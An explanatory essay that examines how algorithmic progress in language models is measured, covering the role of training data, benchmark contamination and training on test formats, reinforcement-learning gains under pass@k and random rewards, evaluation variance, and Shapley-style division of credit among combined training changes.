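The effect of better data also seems likely to persist in larger models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting text and found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores of models with 412 million parameters and those of models with 6.9 billion, which used almost 300 times more compute. Text that was good for small models was therefore usually good for larger ones too, although the correlation doesn't show whether the gain stayed the same size.

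The old corpora are also too small for larger training runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained by the Chinchilla rule needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. At 10²¹ FLOP it needs nearly 60 billion, which would take more than six passes over OpenWebText. So the advantage of a modern corpus could grow with compute even if filtering mattered less.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

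In a 2025 essay objecting to the term "algorithmic progress", Beren Millidge argued that most of the gain comes from better data. In Millidge's experience, few changes to training procedure in the preceding years had made a large difference. The exceptions were reinforcement learning and a late stage of pretraining on selected text, both of which depend heavily on data.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are nearly identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to the training text, which is larger and matches the skills that tests measure much more closely. He also points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around $1 billion a year.

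Neither the Qwen3 comparison nor developers' spending isolates the effect of data quality. Training on a larger corpus takes more compute, so the Qwen3 comparison does not hold compute fixed. Spending shows that developers expect data to help, but not how much it has helped. Millidge acknowledged that he was arguing from experience, and proposed training models with an old and a new procedure, each on both old and new data. He expected the data to matter more than the procedure, and Patel and Han's experiment supports him, at least in small models.

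The study by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT seems to contradict him. Changes of procedure account for 3,360 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of only 6.5 for everything else. Better text would have to share that factor with better tokenizers, smaller innovations and errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues put the likely contribution of data at no more than 3, because most older web corpora in Li's experiments were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. (Li's own corpus did better, with a claimed gain of 10.)

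But the factor of 6.5 is very uncertain. The study's range for the contribution of procedures, 485 to 35,860, would leave anything from a factor of 45 to nothing. The totals also describe how well models predict text, while Millidge is interested in what models can do. Well-chosen text could improve test scores a great deal without much reducing the loss on ordinary prose.

The two experiments also cover different changes. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues explain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. Patel and Han's oldest recipe already used a Transformer, and they divided compute efficiently in every run, so their results could not include the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. For the remaining changes of procedure, Gundlach and colleagues find a factor of 2.6, close to Patel and Han's 3.7. The Transformer may therefore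 have helped far more than any improvement in text, while most later changes of procedure helped less than the improvements in text over the same years.

### Leaked answers and practice questions

Training data can raise a model's test score without making the model more useful, most simply when it includes the test's questions and answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that during fine-tuning this looks just like real learning, because the loss falls and accuracy rises as usual. If the developer changed the training procedure at the same time, people would attribute the gain to the procedure.

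Developers can search for such leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU from their corpus and retrained, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaks probably did not cause their gain. Outsiders can rarely run such checks because they don't have the training data. Most developers also publish no figures on overlap, according to *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

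Training on practice questions has a similar effect, even when no test questions leak. Vicuna and Alpaca are two fine-tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA model. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that Vicuna, whose fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of one kind of language exercise, improved by 10.6% on that exercise, while Alpaca, whose data contained none, improved by 3.1%. The two models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the examples caused the larger gain.

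Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training. They don't consider it cheating. Some developers add exam-style questions to the pretraining text, while others choose the mixture of text that gives the best test scores, as Li and colleagues did with their filter. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further by ranking web documents by their similarity to test questions and keeping the top 10% of tokens.

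To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

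Much of that lead depended on the format of the questions, though in a study of published models it would look like software progress. MMLU lists four possible answers, and the model chooses one. Cloze scoring leaves out the list and checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored three tests both ways, then repeated the multiple-choice version after giving every model the same practice. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in points.

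| Test | Multiple choice | Cloze scoring | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had known more or memorised the answers, they should also have led under cloze scoring, but they did not.

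### Giving every model the same preparation

To correct for differences in how much models had already trained on test-like questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them at equal compute fell to half a point on both tests.

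They tested the method by creating a gap themselves. Fine-tuning only some of the older models gave those models leads of 8.6 and 22.3 points, close to the natural gaps. Fine-tuning all the models further then reduced both leads to 0.6 points.

The correction also lowers the measured rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy achieved at each level of compute and measured how far the newer models had raised that curve. When all the models had equal practice, the improvement was about one-sixth as large.

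Equal scores at equal compute can still hide some real progress, because newer models tend to be small for the amount of text they read, which wastes training compute. Llama 3 8B closely matched the much larger Llama 2 70B at similar compute despite this handicap. The mathematics result is also ambiguous, because an older model may learn mathematics as well as the test format from 600,000 problems. If newer models had learned real skills from similar problems, the correction would remove that advantage too.

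Later work supports the general approach. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests. They compared the tests' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Giving the models this equal preparation raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. For pretrained models, the loss before fine-tuning also predicted the test scores afterwards, which supports comparing procedures by loss.

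The choice of practice material remains a weakness. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative first trains the model on only one question with a known answer. The model then practises on the test questions without the answers, and gets a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. To check for overfitting to the test, they let models practise on half of the questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

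Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of those versions were on average 27 points higher than the original model's, but the gap almost vanished after every model had been trained for the test. The published scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the original gap. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that distillation taught them more than how to take the test.

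## How are gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning judged?

Most of the experiments described so far concern pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

For this kind of reinforcement learning, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a common version, the training program compares each reward with the average for that problem, then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less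 likely.

Adding a reinforcement learning stage changes four things at once. The objective changes from predicting the next token to getting the final answer right. Training uses more compute. The model learns from new data, namely the problems and its own attempts at them. It also learns to write longer answers, which take more compute every time someone uses it. Answer length is especially hard to account for because a compute-equivalent gain normally counts only training compute.

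### A gain of about ten

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They plotted the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They used the curve to find the compute that corresponds to o1's score, then divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably developed from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they estimated that matching o1 would take about nine times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o used.

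Ho and Berg repeated this for two mathematics tests and for Anthropic's Claude models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They think the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so extra training compute explains little of the gain. Allowing for the full 20% would lower the estimate of 9 to 7.5.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. They treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, so if Anthropic also improved the underlying model, they credited that improvement to reasoning. Later GPT models benefited from better pretraining procedures as well as more compute, which makes the fitted curve too steep, so it understates how much compute the old procedure would need.

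The gain also varies by subject. With its longest reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times larger on Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, than on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning models do best where answers are easy to check, as they are on most tests but much less often in real work.

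They suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these tests. That comparison is doubtful because experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a far larger gain from the Transformer at the scale of modern models.

Davidson and colleagues express the gain from a post-training technique as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. One technique they list is chain-of-thought prompting, a forerunner of reasoning models. The user includes a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. On two sets of mathematics problems, this helped a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about nine times as much compute,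 and the gain from prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

That gain required no training, but it made answers up to ten times longer. A compute-equivalent gain near 10 therefore does not by itself show that training has improved a model. In another, more extreme example from Davidson's list, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests. The gain was more than 2,000 when the model also generated at least 64 answers to each problem and submitted the most common one.

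### Equal compute at answering time

Because users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, Ho and Berg could divide the model's gain into two factors, one from reasoning training and one from extended thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each factor is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

Even the factor for training includes some benefit from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, bringing the total to roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

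A later reanalysis of Epoch AI's data compared the two models at equal answer lengths. It fitted a line to the new model's scores against the logarithm of token count, then used the line to estimate the new model's score at the old model's answer length.

| Test | Total gain in points | Gain at the old model's answer length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 34 | 6 | 28 |
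| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

Longer answers account for 63% to 92% of these gains. The split is approximate because it comes from one pair of models and a straight line cannot describe scores near 0 or 100%.

Training may have caused more than 6 of the 34 points on MATH, because the table measures its effect only when both models write short answers. If both could write 30 times as much, the old model might ramble or stop early. In that case, training would have caused nearly the whole gain by teaching the model to use the extra tokens. How to divide credit between training and the longer answers it makes useful is a separate problem. The practical test is to give the old model the larger budget in whatever form suits it best, such as many attempts at each problem.

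The comparison with pretraining also leaves out running costs. Under Chinchilla's rule, ten times the training compute would train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token would cost about 3.2 times as much to generate. A reasoning model that writes 20 times as many tokens costs about 20 times as much per answer. A company that answers enough questions could therefore spend less overall by training the larger model, even though the reasoning model is much cheaper to train.

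### Many attempts by the original model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models from before and after reinforcement learning the same number of attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, then

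pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To see how the ranking can reverse, suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 80% but lowers the rate on B to zero.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solves only one of the two problems, while the original model almost always solves both.

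Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when both models had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

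With so many attempts, a model might guess the right answer after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

In the same study, Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on one model by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the original model's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a model distilled from a stronger one beat the original however many attempts each had, which suggests that it had learned new ways of solving problems from the stronger model.

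The first-attempt gain is still a real improvement for most users, and reinforcement learning caused it in these experiments. Someone who makes 256 attempts needs a way to recognise the right one. Programmers can often run tests, but a person asking for medical advice or a legal argument usually has no such check. The results do suggest, however, that the pretrained model could already produce most of the solutions.

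*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent fall in pass@k after reinforcement learning, but it tested only up to ten attempts. One trained model it covered, DeepScaleR, led its original model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. This shrinking lead is compatible with Yue's results, in which the original models often needed many more than ten attempts to overtake the trained ones.

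Longer or better-designed training might also expand what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that presenting training problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond its original limits. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the original. Their experiments used models that are small by current standards, so the limit they found may not apply to the much larger training runs leading developers have done since.

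### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used random rewards much as a drug trial uses a placebo, to find out how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the rewards being correct. Training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

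| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required answer format, whether or not the answer was right | 13.8 |

Compared with a control that used random rewards, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained depended on the rewards being correct. Without this control, researchers would have credited all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers.

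Random rewards can change a model because of a safeguard in GRPO called clipping, which limits how far training can move a token's probability in one round. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, but no probability exceeds 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping does stop it from falling below 0.72. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so likely tokens tend to become even more likely.

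Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes out its reasoning as computer code, which is a useful habit even though the model cannot run the code. Training with spurious rewards strengthened this habit, raising the share of answers with such code from 65% to more than 90%. A follow-up note by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt, with no training.

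The result depends heavily on the starting model. Spurious rewards often did not help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same setup and again found large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but little or no benefit for a Llama model. The gains were also small for a version of the Qwen model that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Anyone who tests a new reinforcement learning method only on Qwen's pretrained models could easily mistake a property of those models for a benefit of the method.

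Researchers still disagree about why Qwen responds this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes three explanations, including clipping and the possibility that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that the newer Qwen3-8B also improved with wrong rewards while Llama and OLMo models did not, and also attributes this to memorised questions.

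The third explanation is that bad rewards harm strong models less. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping is too weak to explain the gains, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. In this account, random rewards harm a model when they favour wrong attempts over right ones, and the harm is smaller if the model usually answers correctly.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested part of that explanation by training two versions of an OLMo 2 model, saved at different stages of its pretraining, on the same written answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed even though the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was identical for both, so something about the models themselves must also matter.

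A gain from random rewards is still an effect of the training run, but the control rules out the claim that the model improved by learning which answers were right. This matters for predicting the effect of further training, because a model that already writes code in 90% of its answers can gain little by doing so more often.

### Repeated tests and a fair baseline

Tests of reasoning are often very short. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each question right, its score will vary between attempts with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

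Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, moved scores by up to 15%. Even running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8%. Many papers had compared new models' scores with published scores from other set-ups, sometimes after a single run.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on the same system, with the best settings for each. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and three on MATH-500. The table gives some of their results before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent.

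| Starting model | Trained version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

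The gains of 10 to 15% that Open-RS's developers had reported on several tests disappeared, as did most other gains in models that had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Among these models, only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the tests.

Gains were much more reliable when reinforcement learning started from an ordinary pretrained model, but they often failed to carry over to newer questions. Oat-Zero improved by 7 points on the 2024 AIME but barely improved on the 2025 AIME, while Open Reasoner Zero improved on both.

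Hochlehnert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model gave larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 26.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 15.7% for Open Reasoner Zero. But OpenThinker's training solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Developers of small models can use the comparison to choose a method, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning matters less for AI progress.

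The wording around a question also affects the baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's pretrained models did much worse on questions in Qwen's official chat format. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cope with a format, so a researcher who tests the original model in an unsuitable format will mistake this adaptation for better reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions, by contrast, did worse without their usual format. A fair comparison therefore needs the best prompt for each model, just as a fair test of optimizers needs the best learning rate for each.

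### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All these experiments used small models. For the largest ones, outsiders usually see only the finished model, and Epoch AI's Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate even its growth rate. OpenAI published some unusual evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

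The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen to about 0.76. Pachocki notes that reasoning before answering greatly improves what a model can do without lowering this loss. The loss therefore leaves out most of the benefit of reinforcement learning and longer answers, which makes it useful for separating that benefit from the gains due to pretraining.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

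One objection, reported by Mowshowitz, is that the figures may not be corrected for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Its larger vocabulary tends to raise the loss per token. Suppose it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96, so a newer model that scored 0.91 would have improved by 5%. With the exponent of about 0.05 that researchers usually find for total loss, that improvement would be equivalent to using nearly three times as much compute.

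The held-out test text is another weakness. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that there is little of it, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. The text is also all code from one company, so the loss might not reflect improvements in how well models predict scientific writing or ordinary prose.

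Even if the loss was flat, OpenAI may have been improving its pretraining procedure and using the improvement to save compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A flat loss shows that the pretrained models did not get much better at predicting this code. Without knowing how much compute each model used, we can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

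Mowshowitz's conclusion is still plausible, because GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4 and a tokenizer correction is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But it only attributes the gains to post-training, which includes new practice problems, text from other models, more compute and longer answers, as well as better learning algorithms.

Pachocki attributes much of the more recent gains to pretraining. He reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics after the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz objects that many things were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the results.

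Microsoft has since tested its pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819, which it describes as close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. If the finished models differ greatly in ability, pretraining loss can't explain the difference, though the two companies' post-training will have differed in data and compute as well as procedure.

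## How is credit divided when changes combine or could replace each other?

Post-training usually introduces several changes at once, and some of them work only in combination. A large collection of problems with checkable answers is of little use without a method for learning from them, such as reinforcement learning, which in turn needs the problems. In such cases, the separate effects may not add up to the total gain, even if each is measured correctly.

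Two changes to a training procedure can be what economists call complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. They can also be substitutes, meaning they do the same job, so having both adds little.

### Changes that need each other

Suppose that change X alone gives one doubling of effective compute, change Y alone gives none, and the two together give three, an eightfold gain. (Doublings are convenient because gains that multiply become numbers that add.)

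A researcher who starts with the old procedure and tries each change separately will credit X with one doubling and Y with none. That adds up to one doubling, although the two changes together produced three. Another researcher starts with the new procedure and removes one change at a time. Removing X loses all three doublings, because Y alone gives none. Removing Y loses two, because X alone still gives one. If this researcher credits each change with the doublings lost when it is removed, the total is five.

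Neither has made a mistake. Two of the three doublings appear only when X and Y are both present. Adding changes one at a time misses those two doublings, while removing changes one at a time counts them twice. Ablations usually remove one change at a time, so this double counting could explain why Gundlach and colleagues predicted a 21.7-fold gain from separate tests but measured only a 7.9-fold gain.

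The two methods agree if changes act independently. Recipes and corpora had roughly independent effects on test scores in Patel and Han's grid, where adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variance.

### The Shapley rule

A common compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory as a fair way to split what a group of players has earned together. A researcher lists every order in which the changes could be made, credits each change with what it adds at its point in each order, and averages those credits over all the orders.

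| Order of arrival | Credit to X | Credit to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 1 | 2 |
| Y, then X | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

For n changes, the formula is

credit of change i = average over all n! orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of changes that arrive before i, and v is the gain from a set of changes.

The credits always add up to the total gain, here three doublings. Two changes that have the same effect in every combination get equal credit, and a change that never has any effect gets none. If performance is the sum of two scores, each change's credit is the sum of its credits for the two scores. Shapley's rule is the only one with all these properties.

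People who want different properties can choose a different rule. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) mentions a similar method with different weights, which statisticians have used to divide up how well a formula fits its data. The weights matter once there are three or more changes. Suppose three changes give three doublings together but nothing if any one is missing. Shapley's rule credits each change with one doubling. A rule that gives equal weight to all four combinations of the other two changes credits each with only 0.75, so the credits add up to 2.25 doublings instead of three.

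Shapley values are a convention for sharing credit, not a prediction of what happens if a developer drops a change. In the example with X and Y, Y's Shapley value is one doubling, but dropping Y from the new procedure loses two. X's Shapley value is two doublings, but adding X to the old procedure gains one, and dropping it from the new procedure loses three. No experiment on these models would show a difference of two doublings for X or one for Y.

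The credits also depend on how the researcher lists the changes. Y might consist of a new network component and a special learning-rate schedule, neither of which does anything without the other. If the researcher lists them as two changes, X's credit falls from 2 to 1.67 and each part of Y gets 0.67, which raises Y's combined credit by a third even though the model is the same.

The division of credit also depends on the choice of baseline. *Who's responsible?* (2019) adapts the rule to divide credit between a learning algorithm and its training examples, measuring the algorithm against a baseline algorithm. Suppose reinforcement learning and a set of checkable problems together give three doublings, and neither gives anything alone. Each then gets credit for 1.5. But without reinforcement learning, the developer might have fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same problems and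 gained two doublings. Measured against that alternative, reinforcement learning gets only 0.5 and the problems get 2.5.

The full calculation also requires a result for every combination of changes. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, and the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue have about 69 billion, far too many to train a model for each. Researchers can instead fit a formula to existing models and calculate the shares from it, as Epoch AI did for image recognition, but the shares will be unreliable if the formula is.

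### Changes that can replace each other

Now suppose that X and Y each give two doublings alone, but still only two when combined. Testing each change separately credits them with four doublings in total. Removing each from the finished procedure credits them with zero in total, because the remaining change still gives both doublings. Shapley's rule credits each with one doubling.

The zero is the most misleading of these results. If the developer adopted X in March and Y in June, X produced the whole gain and Y added nothing. Yet an ablation in July would show that the model is just as good without X. That result is useful if the developer wants to simplify the procedure, but it is wrong as an account of how the model improved, because before June the gain would have been smaller without X.

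Researchers can detect substitutes by removing them together. If removing X or Y alone changes nothing but removing both reduces the gain by two doublings, the pair matters even though neither change is indispensable. The six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared are probably substitutes. They gave almost the same results on one model, so removing any one would hardly matter, but removing all six would eliminate the gain from reinforcement learning.

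Recording what each component does during training can also help. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, did this for gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large corrections. With large batches, clipping was often active, and training failed without it. It was active less often with small batches, and the models did equally well without it, so a researcher who tested clipping only with small batches would conclude that it was useless.

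### Tuned SGD against Adam

The same study provides a real case of substitutes. Researchers long believed that Transformers needed Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, and some had reported that the simpler optimizer SGD could not train Transformer language models at all. Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD does work.

They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. Momentum averages recent corrections to smooth out changes in direction. Batch size here is the number of 512-token passages the model processes between adjustments. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

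| Optimizer | Batch size 64 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 28.8 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| SGD | 30.8 | 33.1 | 65.9 |

Adam is far better than SGD with large batches but only slightly better with small ones. Someone who starts with SGD and a batch size of 1,024 can therefore get most of the improvement by changing either the optimizer or the batch size. Switching to Adam lowers the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.81, and switching to a batch size of 64 lowers it by 0.76. Doing both lowers it by only 0.83, so changing back from Adam to SGD at the smaller batch size raises the loss by just 0.07.

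An ablation that uses small batches would therefore credit Adam with 0.07, while one that uses large batches would credit it with 0.81. Shapley's rule gives Adam 0.44 and the smaller batches 0.39, but a developer who changes only one of them won't see an effect of about 0.4.

Srećković and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter up or down by a fixed amount. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the right direction. If the estimate is right 60% of the time, the wrong moves cancel most of the right ones, and net progress is 20% of the distance moved. If a larger batch makes it right 70% of the time, net progress doubles to 40%. SGD instead adjusts each parameter in proportion to the estimated slope, so the noise averages out and larger batches do not increase the average progress per adjustment. But a fixed amount of text allows only one-sixteenth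 as many adjustments at a batch size of 1,024 as at 64, so SGD falls behind Adam.

They also tested which part of Adam helps with large batches. Combining the direction of Adam's adjustments with the size of SGD's gave a result close to ordinary Adam, while the opposite combination behaved like SGD. In this experiment, nearly all the credit goes to the direction, and there is little interaction between direction and size.

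SGD even beat Adam in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but the comparison may have put Adam at a disadvantage. Adam sets the size of its adjustments using a running average of recent squared corrections. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) found that this average should cover the same amount of text whatever the batch size. Srećković's group kept the averaging setting fixed, so with very small batches the average covered much less text than usual. When Marek and colleagues also tuned that setting, in a model with 30 million parameters, SGD and Adam did about equally well at the smallest batch sizes.

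Many developers also cannot use the substitute. Small batches require far more adjustments, one after another, and each batch is too little work to spread easily over thousands of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128. They measured a 1.67-fold gain from AdamW at a batch size of 64, even with momentum set as Srećković's group recommended. Adam is therefore much harder to replace in a large run on many chips than in a small run on one, where SGD with small batches can nearly replace it.

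A good alternative can replace a method only if people know about it. In 2020, a laboratory without Adam would have had to discover the right settings for SGD or accept a much worse model.

### Recurrent models that rival the Transformer

A similar question arises for the Transformer, which gets most of the credit for past algorithmic progress in the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. They compared it with an LSTM of the kind available before 2017 and deliberately left out later designs. One of these is xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. Both are recurrent, meaning that they carry information forward in a memory of fixed size, but developers can train xLSTM on many tokens in parallel.

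*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTMs with Transformers in 672 training runs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This maximum is about 400,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer that Gundlach's group trained. At every level of compute, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer.

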